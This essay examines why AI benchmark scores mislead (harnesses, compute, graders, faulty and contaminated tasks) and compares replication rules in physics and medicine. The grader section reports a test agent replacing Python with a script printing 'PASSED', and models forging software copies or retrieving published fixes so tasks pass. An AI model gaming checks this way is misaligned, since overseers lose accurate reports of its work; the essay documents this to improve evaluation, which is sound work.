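A prompt can determine whether a model attempts the kind of answer the grader wants. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which Grok's developer xAI paid for, gives an example. MathArena, which runs independent mathematics tests, gave Grok 4 the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which call for full proofs. The model scored 12%, and most of its responses stated an answer without any proof. xAI suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, and the score rose to 21%. Both scores were partial credit on a handful of problems, so chance may account for some of the rise. Older models were sensitive to much smaller changes. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a study in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers moved accuracy by up to 25 points.

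The best recent experiment on harnesses, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), gives a more reassuring result. It ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the same 642 programming tasks, with the same time limit and no internet access. One harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files.

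| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. The harness often affected cost more than accuracy. For example, Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another.

Other comparisons have found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. It also cites a swing of nearly 48 points for one model on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which is too large to be chance even with so few tasks. Dan and colleagues probably found smaller effects partly because models scoring above 95% have little room to differ. Inkling, which had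 more room, showed the largest gap. They had also repaired their benchmark before the experiment, so faulty tasks were less likely to interact with the harness.

Small harness experiments are easy to overinterpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points was a difference of four tasks, and chance variation between runs could account for about two of them.

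A harness can also change which model comes first. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to see how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, and for *q* questions and *h* harnesses it is

reliability = M ÷ (M + Q/q + H/h + E/(q × h))

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *Q* measures how much particular questions suit particular models, *H* measures the same for harnesses, and *E* is the remaining noise. Adding questions shrinks the terms that contain *q* but does not change *H/h*. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses each. Adding unlimited similar questions would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10.

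Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its harness) were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. For models alone, the reliability of the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for someone choosing a product without reliably showing which company has the better model.

### Test-time compute, tools and number of attempts

More computation lets a model try more approaches and check its work. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, changing only the computation setting moved the score by 45 points. No other setting discussed here has changed a current model's score as much in a controlled test.

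Tools can change what a question tests. xAI reported higher scores for Grok 4 on AIME, a school mathematics contest, when the model could run Python programs. Epoch AI objected that the contest's problems are meant to be solved by hand. One problem asks how many combinations of three whole numbers, each up to 729, satisfy a condition on their cubes. No model had solved it without tools when Epoch AI wrote, but a short program can check every combination.

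Extra attempts can raise or lower a score, depending on how the tester counts them. One system in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. All three figures are correct, but the highest is relevant to a user who can recognize a good solution and discard the rest, and the lowest to a user who needs the system to work every time.

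A harness can also make many attempts and submit only one. In MathArena's olympiad test, each model wrote 32 answers to each problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, a method that had almost doubled scores on proofs in MathArena's earlier work. A reader who sees only "one answer per problem" would not know that the model had chosen that answer from 32.

### Machine resources

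An agent installs software and runs programs on a computer, and that computer's memory and processing power affect the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of both for each task. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Their system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

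They then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but barely changed the score, because the model would have failed most of the tasks that had crashed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software. With little memory, the installation crashes before they write any code, although a solution that needs less memory exists.

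The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their machines. By this standard, readers should doubt many of the leads that AI companies announce, including some of Anthropic's. The engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the servers running the model were busier at some hours, though they did not measure this properly. A developer can reserve machines for its tests, but an outside tester usually can't, so an outside score may be lower for reasons unrelated to the model.

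### Automated graders

Researchers can isolate the grader's effect by having two graders mark the same answer. Dan and colleagues did this when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where hidden tests check the code a model writes. The old grading program could not install its tests if the model had edited a certain kind of supporting file, even when the task required that edit. This error caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail, and the repaired grader eliminated it.

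Graders can also pass work that should fail. The old program ran on the same machine as the agent, so the researchers wrote a test agent that solved nothing, replaced the machine's Python software with a script that printed "PASSED", and got full marks. Real models did something similar on a few tasks. When they could not download a piece of software, they forged a copy, and the solution passed on the machine where they had worked. The researchers now move each solution to a clean machine before grading it, and the forgeries failed there.

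AI models that grade free text can be just as easy to fool. Fodor describes an experiment in which a program gave the same response to every instruction. Its designers had formatted the response to confuse automated graders, and it fooled GPT-4 about 80% of the time. GPT-4 is now very old, so the figure is weak evidence about current graders, but a developer could still train a model to produce whatever its grader scores highly.

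Human graders do not solve this problem if they work for the developer. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 62% on the US math olympiad, but its own staff graded the proofs. Epoch AI would prefer outside graders who do not know which model wrote each proof. Failing that, it suggests that companies publish the marking guide in advance and the graded proofs afterwards. It noted that no company had done so.

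### Faulty questions

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Each task describes a real bug in a public program, and hidden tests check the model's repair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who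 fixes the bug correctly but picks a different name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected, and the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. But the 82 tasks are still 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures would be caused by flaws in the benchmark. An audit of tasks that a model failed will also rarely find tests that are too easy to pass.

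The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, so OpenAI may have gained a strategic advantage by retiring it. However, OpenAI's next audit embarrassed the company, which had told other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

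Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, then repaired 391 of the tasks and dropped 89. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading files. When they corrected a task's instructions, they asked a second engineer to solve the task from the new text alone, and kept the correction only if that solution passed. One task asked for the names of installed applications. The hidden test expected "Sample", but the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No system had solved this task before the engineers added the missing rule, and all five they checked solved it afterwards. Similarly, after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks, no task in the benchmark remained unsolved.

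### Contamination and answers found online

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from popular public programs, so the correct repairs are likely to be in the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details that the models could only have memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced some of the original repairs. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

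A model that can recite an answer might have solved the task anyway, so recitation does not prove that memory raised its score. The faulty tasks provide better evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the program had introduced this setting. A solver without prior knowledge of the program would probably have failed that task, so the benchmark was rewarding familiarity with the answer.

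Agents with internet access can look up a published fix instead of remembering it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of them. Cursor then blocked most internet access and removed the fix from the files' history. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor competes with Opus, but the larger drop was in Composer's score, which makes the result easier to believe.

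Dan and colleagues saw the same thing. One leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those again once they blocked the source. Some of the 114 losses would have occurred anyway, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. They also describe a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which allows for this by counting changes in both directions. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's successes became failures and only 15 failures became successes. If the leaks had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal.

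Blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorized in training. The tasks in the repaired benchmark are older than the models that now score up to 99.4% on it, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do nothing about memorized answers. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model without the data that may contain the answers, so they have to compare its scores on old and new questions. Fodor reports an early example in which GPT-4 scored 65% on public physics questions and 26% on newly generated ones, though some of that difference may be because the new questions were harder.

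### Which causes a reproduction would expose

Because a reproduction keeps the model, questions and settings the same, it can expose only what changes from one run to the next.

| Cause of a misleading score | Reproduction with the same settings | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| luck in a single run | score changes | several more runs |
| best of many lucky runs | score usually falls | a fresh test of the winner |
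| prompt, harness, compute or machine | same score returns | changing that setting |
| answers found online | same score returns | blocking the internet |
| faulty grader | same score returns | grading the same answers another way |
| faulty questions | same score returns | having experts check the questions |
| lucky choice of questions | same score returns | new questions |
| memorized answers | same score returns | new questions |

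Every laboratory that repeats a contaminated test gets the same inflated score, apart from chance variation, and each repetition may make people more confident in a wrong conclusion. Reproduction can still reveal that a company did not disclose important settings, because outsiders without them may consistently get a different score.

Choosing the best variant also belongs partly in the last two rows. Some of the winner's luck is that it happens to suit the benchmark's particular questions, and that advantage will recur every time someone repeats the test.

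A tester can check whether new questions are harder than the old ones by giving both sets to models whose training ended before either set was public. If those models do equally well on both, the new questions are probably no harder, and a newer model that does much worse on the new questions has probably memorized some of the old ones.

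## Whether replication rules work: evidence from physics and medicine

Physicists and medical researchers met most of these problems long before AI developers did. Particle physicists kept finding new particles that turned out to be chance fluctuations, and drug researchers could measure many outcomes and report the one that looked best. Both fields responded with rules. In physics these are customs that physicists enforce among themselves, while several of the medical rules are law.

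### The five-standard-error threshold

Particle physicists often look for a new particle by colliding known ones and counting what comes out. A new particle appears as a bump on a graph, where one range of masses contains more events than known processes should produce. The expected number also varies by chance, so physicists measure a bump in standard errors:

significance = (events observed − events expected) ÷ standard error of the expected number

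If physicists expect 100 events, chance typically moves the count by about 10 (the standard error, which is the square root of 100), so 150 events would be five standard errors too many. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only when an excess reaches this "five sigma" threshold. Chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries.

Physicists need such a high threshold because they run so many searches. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) cites an estimate by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld that his field was producing "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year". If each were a separate opportunity for a false result, chance alone would produce about 135 false bumps a year at three standard errors, three a year at four, and one every 35 years at five. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013)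 traces the threshold to the particle searches of the 1960s, when later experiments failed to confirm many of the alleged particles. It quotes the advice that a smaller bump "calls only for a repeat of the experiment".

The threshold also allows for errors that researchers have underestimated. A systematic error, such as one caused by a badly set clock, pushes every measurement in the same direction, so collecting more data does not reduce it. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if such errors dominate and are twice as large as the researchers thought, a result reported as five standard errors is really only 2.5. Chance is about 20,000 times more likely to produce a result of 2.5 standard errors than one of five.

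Lyons thinks a single threshold for every claim is too blunt. He suggests three standard errors for a process that established theory already predicts, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He also says it may be worth checking whether false claims really are rarer at five standard errors than at four, which suggests that nobody had done so. There are good reasons for the five-standard-error rule, the best known in physics, but its effect appears not to have been measured.

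AI companies also test many variants on many benchmarks, so there are many opportunities for a lead to arise by chance. But a five-standard-error rule would disqualify most of the leads they announce. On a benchmark with 500 questions, two models that score around 50% would have to differ by about 16 points to meet the rule. Reliably detecting a true gap of 2 points under this rule would take about 42,500 questions per model, instead of the 9,800 needed at the usual 5% significance level.

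### Blind analysis and rival detectors

A high threshold gives little protection if researchers adjust their analysis until the bump grows. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) describes the usual defence, blind analysis. Before looking at the data that might contain the new particle, researchers develop every step of the analysis on simulated data, or on real data that should not contain the signal, and their colleagues agree to accept whatever result comes out. When researchers are measuring a quantity, their software can instead add a secret number to the result, which they subtract after making all their decisions.

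In 1981, physicists at Stanford reported that 14 of 39 measurements on small metal balls showed the fractional electric charge of a free quark. Quarks have otherwise been found only inside larger particles. The physicists had decided which runs to keep and which corrections to make while they could see the charges. Luis Alvarez suggested adding a random number to hide the charges, and the group published no further results. This makes it most likely that the physicists' choices had created the signal, but does not prove it.

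Large colliders also have more than one detector. At the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, the detectors ATLAS and CMS each have their own team of more than 3,000 physicists. The detectors observe the same kinds of collisions but use different technology, so a fault in one is unlikely to recur in the other. The teams compete, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

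The search for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the mechanism that gives other particles mass, used all these safeguards. In December 2011 both teams reported what they had seen only as hints of the particle. They then collected more data, and CMS fixed and approved its procedures before it looked at the range where the particle might appear. On 4 July 2012 both teams announced a new particle of about the same mass, each with evidence of about five standard errors, so the public heard about the discovery and its replication on the same day.

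Two detectors can still agree by chance. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a later bump that ATLAS saw at 3.9 standard errors and CMS at 3.4. It disappeared when they collected more data. The threshold of five standard errors worked as intended in this case, because neither result reached it.

A more troubling case began in 2003, when four experiments reported evidence for a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, at 4 to 5 standard errors. Six more experiments supported them over the next couple of years. Larger experiments then found no sign of the particle, including one that repeated an original study with the same reaction and beam energy but far more data. Junk and Lyons list poor estimates of the background, selection of data without blinding, and bad luck as possible reasons for the false results. The ten positive results were weak evidence because several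 of the experiments may have made the same mistakes. Similarly, everyone who tests a model on a contaminated benchmark gets the same inflated score.

No law requires any of this, and physicists comply largely because they share the apparatus. Nobody can build a private Large Hadron Collider, and the team that runs a detector controls its data and decides what its members may present. At CDF, a detector near Chicago, researchers had to present each result twice to a working group, answer every question and write a full explanation before they could show it to outsiders. The whole team then had to review the result further before publication, which could take months or years. Journals add some pressure, because they are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for a result below the threshold.

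### Three announcements that failed

Three famous claims reached the public before anyone had replicated them. They show how long correction takes and what speeds it up, but not how often physics announcements fail.

**Faster-than-light neutrinos.** Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. On 23 September 2011 the team behind OPERA, a detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent 730 km from CERN had arrived sooner than light would have. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) at first put the lead at 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The paper's two stated errors combine to about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard errors from zero and passed the physicists' threshold.

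OPERA announced its neutrino result with a press release and a webcast, as with cold fusion, but it also published its methods the same day. CERN called for independent measurements before anyone accepted or rejected the result, in its press release *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012, with later updates).

OPERA repeated the test that autumn. In the original test, the neutrinos came from pulses of protons lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody knew exactly when a given neutrino had left CERN. CERN now sent pulses of 3 nanoseconds, and about 20 neutrinos again seemed to arrive early. This ruled out the long pulses as the explanation, but the repeat used the same faulty clock system.

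The main fault was a badly connected optical fibre, which delayed OPERA's clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos seem early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly offset this effect. The team confirmed the fault using cosmic-ray particles that had crossed OPERA and then a neighbouring detector. Their apparent travel time had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the fibre. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos' lead was 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the margin of error.

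ICARUS, a rival detector at Gran Sasso, had its own timing equipment. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with an error of about 10 nanoseconds. This was better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 neutrinos because OPERA's clock was faulty and ICARUS's was independent of it. OPERA disclosed the suspected faults after five months, and in June 2012, eight and a half months after the announcement, four experiments reported speeds consistent with that of light.

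On 17 March 2014, the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced at a Harvard press conference that it had found a swirling pattern in the polarization of the oldest light in the universe, at more than five standard errors. The team attributed the pattern to gravitational waves from the universe's first moments. The pattern was real, but dust in our galaxy can produce it too. The team had observed at only one frequency, so it could not tell the two causes apart, and it had relied on rough estimates of the dust.

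The European satellite Planck had already mapped the same part of the sky at several frequencies. In September 2014 its team showed that dust might account for the whole signal. The two teams then combined their data, and at the end of January 2015, ten and a half months after the announcement, they reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves. The team that announced the signal had measured it correctly but misinterpreted it. A company can make the same mistake when it reports a correct benchmark score but claims a more general ability than the score supports.

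On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers online about LK-99, a grey-black material made of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed that it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C, meaning that it carried electricity without resistance under those conditions. Every known superconductor needs extreme cold or very high pressure. The papers included the recipe, the ingredients were cheap, and a laboratory with a furnace could make the material in days.

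The first attempts gave mixed results, and some samples partly levitated over a magnet, as a superconductor can. Researchers in China then showed that copper sulphide, an impurity left over from the recipe, changes its resistance sharply near 104 °C, which explained the original measurements. A Max Planck Institute group in Stuttgart grew crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators. By mid-August, less than four weeks after the papers appeared, most specialists considered the matter settled. The decisive test did not follow the original recipe, which illustrates Junk and Lyons's point that a changed experiment can be more informative than an exact copy.

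| Claim | What was wrong | Time to correction | What made it quick to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | clock signal | 8½ months | other detectors in the same beam |
| BICEP2 | interpretation | 10½ months | a satellite's maps of the same sky |
| LK-99 | impurity in the material | under 4 weeks | a published recipe and cheap ingredients |

The five-standard-error threshold did not prevent the mistaken OPERA and BICEP2 announcements, because neither error was due to chance. Checks with independent equipment or purer material exposed the mistakes. Physicists could have waited for those checks before holding press conferences, but no custom was strong enough to make them wait.

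### Registering medical trials

A medical trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome, researchers who measure 20 independent outcomes have a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. They can then present it as what they were looking for all along. Trial registration, medicine's form of preregistration, requires researchers to enter the trial in a public database and name its primary outcome, the one that will decide whether the treatment worked.

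In 1997 the US Congress created a registry of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication from 2005. Registering requires little beyond paperwork, but researchers lose the freedom to change their main question later.

Many researchers ignored the rule. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. The leading journals could refuse unregistered trials, but researchers could still publish them elsewhere.

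*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence that registration works. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

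Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been free to choose which outcome to treat as the main one, nearly half of these trials could have reported success, not far below the 57% of earlier trials that did.

However, a before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, because other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more closely involved in running trials. Because every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of time.

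Their list of trials allows a partial check on whether benefits became rarer because later trials used outcomes that were harder to improve. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are often easier to improve than survival. But benefits also became rarer among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, falling from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

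The starting dates weaken the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, when the registry opened. Registration may still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced the design of those 18 trials.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug at least as often as unregistered ones, even after allowing for size, blinding and industry funding. Companies may have registered their most promising trials first, which would hide any reduction in favourable results caused by registration. Registration probably makes it harder to switch outcomes, but these studies leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

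### The duty to publish results

When a trial is registered, outsiders know it exists and can notice if its results never appear. A 2007 US law also requires the results of many trials to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The penalty for not posting them can reach $10,000 a day. Regulators spelled out the requirements in a rule that took effect in 2017.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. They reported in The Lancet in 2020 that 41% had met the deadline and only 64% had posted results at all.

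Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined studies of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2016 and 2024. Excluding trials that never posted results, the average wait for clinical trial results to be posted was 841 days for 2016 and 1,226 days for 2020. The law permits delays for drugs still awaiting approval and does not cover every trial, so these averages do not directly measure lawbreaking.

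The most likely reason for the poor compliance is that the FDA hardly enforced the rule. By 2021, according to Narayan and colleagues, it had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected no fines, although it could have charged an estimated $19 billion. Posting results takes some staff time and may reveal that a product failed, so a company that expects no penalty has little reason to do it.

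### One trial or two

The FDA has had much more success with a rule that applies before a drug goes on sale. Since 1962 US law has required "adequate and well-controlled" studies showing that a drug works, and the agency usually took this to mean at least two trials. A company can't sell its drug until it satisfies the FDA, so the agency doesn't need to track down offenders or fine them.

In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary (2026) explain the statistical benefit of a second trial. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in one trial and a 0.06% chance of doing so in two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). But they wrote the article to announce that the FDA, where Makary was then commissioner and Prasad one of his deputies, would normally accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory research on how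 the drug works, evidence from related drugs or patients' records.

The announcement was a smaller change than it may appear. The law firm Gibson Dunn points out in its briefing *One and Done* that Congress has allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. Narayan and colleagues cite research showing that the share of approvals supported by at least two main trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% in 2015–2017. By their own count, 69.4% of the drugs approved in 2024 had only one main trial. The FDA can still demand a second trial, for example when nobody understands how a drug works or when the first trial has a weakness. In December 2026, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* still treated one trial as the agency's standard.

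Prasad and Makary argue that modern drugs have much more science behind them, so fewer useless ones reach a trial. The strength of this argument depends on what share of tested drugs work. Suppose a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If only 10% of tested drugs work, one-fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless, compared with 0.7% of those that pass two. If half of them work, only 2.7% of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. Requiring a second trial also raises the share of working drugs that fail from 10% to 19%.

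A main trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and may take years, during which patients go without a drug that may help them. The two officials also warn that a second trial with a poor comparison treatment can give false assurance, as the pentaquark experiments did in physics. Trial quality therefore matters, but one good trial is still less convincing than two. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

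### When nobody has the protocol

The laboratory research that comes before drug trials has no comparable gatekeeper. The Center for Open Science and the company Science Exchange ran the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Its final results appeared in 2021, after eight years of work.

The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to write a complete protocol, so it had to ask the original scientists for help every time. About a third of them were unhelpful or did not reply. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Missing details were a major reason for dropping the other 143, along with cost, unavailable materials and procedures that did not work as described. These problems overlapped too much to tell how many experiments were dropped only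 because the team lacked a complete protocol.

In the completed replications, the median size of effects that the original papers had reported as positive was 85% smaller than in the originals. Counting positive and null results together, 46% of the effects the team could score passed at least three of its five tests of success. The project's reviewers had approved each plan in advance, but some replications may still have been poorly done and the original results right.

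The original scientists had little to lose by withholding details, because their papers were already in print. A journal has much more power over a researcher before publication than after, just as the FDA has more power over a company before it approves a drug.

### What makes a rule bind

These rules work best when someone can withhold something the researcher needs until the evidence arrives. The table compares the rules and adds the corresponding situation for AI.

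| Rule | What makes it bind | Cost | Situation for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard errors and blind analysis | shared data, co-authors' approval, journals | more data, and months or years of review | each company controls its own model and announcement |
| Rival detectors | public funding and rivalry | a second large detector | models are copyable, but the maker controls access to closed ones |
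| Trial registration | journals, and law for some trials | paperwork and less freedom | companies can announce scores without a journal |
| Publishing all results | fines that the FDA has not collected | staff time and unwelcome disclosures | outsiders can't see the unreported runs |
| Two trials before sale | market approval | $30–150 million per trial, often years | no comparable approval of benchmark claims before sale |
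| Sharing full protocols | mostly goodwill | time to write and answer questions | harnesses and settings are often secret |

AI tests are easier to replicate than experiments in physics and medicine because a company can give every tester exactly the same model, whereas two pieces of palladium or two groups of patients always differ. Repeating a test is also comparatively cheap, since even AISI's simulated network attacks typically cost only a few hundred dollars each. But testing identical copies doesn't expose systematic errors such as contamination, so outsiders also need a different way to test the model, such as new questions or an independently built harness, much as physicists check a result with a rival detector.

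Testers can run a model without knowing how its maker trained it, just as doctors can test a pill without knowing how to manufacture it. Secret test settings are a bigger obstacle than secret training methods, because they leave testers in much the same position as the cancer project's researchers, who had to ask the original scientists how to do the experiment.

The speed at which companies replace their models is harder to accommodate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 1 December AISI was publishing results for its successor. A check as quick as the one on LK-99 would have reached customers while Astra was new, but one that took as long as the checks on OPERA or BICEP2 would have arrived after Astra was replaced. Junk and Lyons argue that physicists can use a strict threshold because a law of nature stays true while they collect more data. A true claim about an AI model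 also stays true, but a customer has little use for it once a better model is on sale. A late check is useful mainly for deciding how far to trust the company's next announcement.

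## The record of outside testing of AI systems

Outside testing with sealed questions is older than most of today's AI companies. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs complained in a letter to an acoustics journal that speech recognition researchers were raising money with glamour and deceit. When the US defence research agency DARPA began a new speech programme in the mid-1980s, it wanted results that nobody could exaggerate, so it had the government laboratory that is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) do the scoring.

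Each team received recordings it had not heard, ran its software on them and returned the transcripts by a deadline. NIST compared these with correct transcripts that it had kept to itself:

word error rate = (words substituted + words missed + words wrongly inserted) ÷ words actually spoken

NIST also restricts what entrants may announce. In its recent contests on recognizing people by voice, a team may publish its own results but may not advertise its rank or claim to have won.

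The speech teams ran the tests on their own computers, so NIST had to trust them not to listen to the recordings and correct the transcripts by hand. In its face recognition tests, NIST instead runs each developer's finished program on its own machines, using police and visa photographs that the developer never sees. In 2018 NIST reported that the best program failed in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. A year later it tested 189 programs from 99 developers and found that many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, a result the developers had little reason to publish themselves.

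But participation was voluntary. Amazon, which was selling its face recognition service to police at the time, stayed out of the 2019 study, saying that the service ran in its cloud and could not easily be handed over. Companies that make closed AI models today don't hand them over either.

### How a blind contest works

The best-known blind contest in science is CASP, which has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists wanted software that could predict it from the amino acid sequence.

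1. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organizers its sequence and hold back the shape.
2. The organizers post the sequence, and each team submits up to five predicted shapes, usually within about three weeks.
3. After the deadline, the organizers compare the predictions with the laboratory's result.
4. Assessors who are not competing judge the predictions, knowing the teams only by number.
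5. The organizers publish everyone's results together.

The main score counts how many of the protein's amino acids are in nearly the right place. If P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on, then

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A prediction scores about 84 if 60% of its amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8. The organizers regard a score of around 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

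At CASP, the protein structure prediction competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020, far ahead of every other team. The lead was so large that the organizers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, gave it a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to determine for ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

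DeepMind announced AlphaFold's result on 30 November 2020, the day CASP released it. DeepMind was making a dramatic scientific claim to the press, as the University of Utah had done with cold fusion, but outsiders had already confirmed DeepMind's claim. CASP had tested AlphaFold's predictions but not the program itself, and other scientists could not run it until DeepMind published the code in July 2021.

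CASP prevents contamination by asking questions whose answers do not exist yet, so a model cannot have memorized them. This works only in fields that keep producing questions whose answers will soon be known, such as protein structure, weather or new mathematics contests. Other fields, such as legal research, do not produce such questions, so most testers of language models have to write their own and keep them secret.

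### Who tests current models

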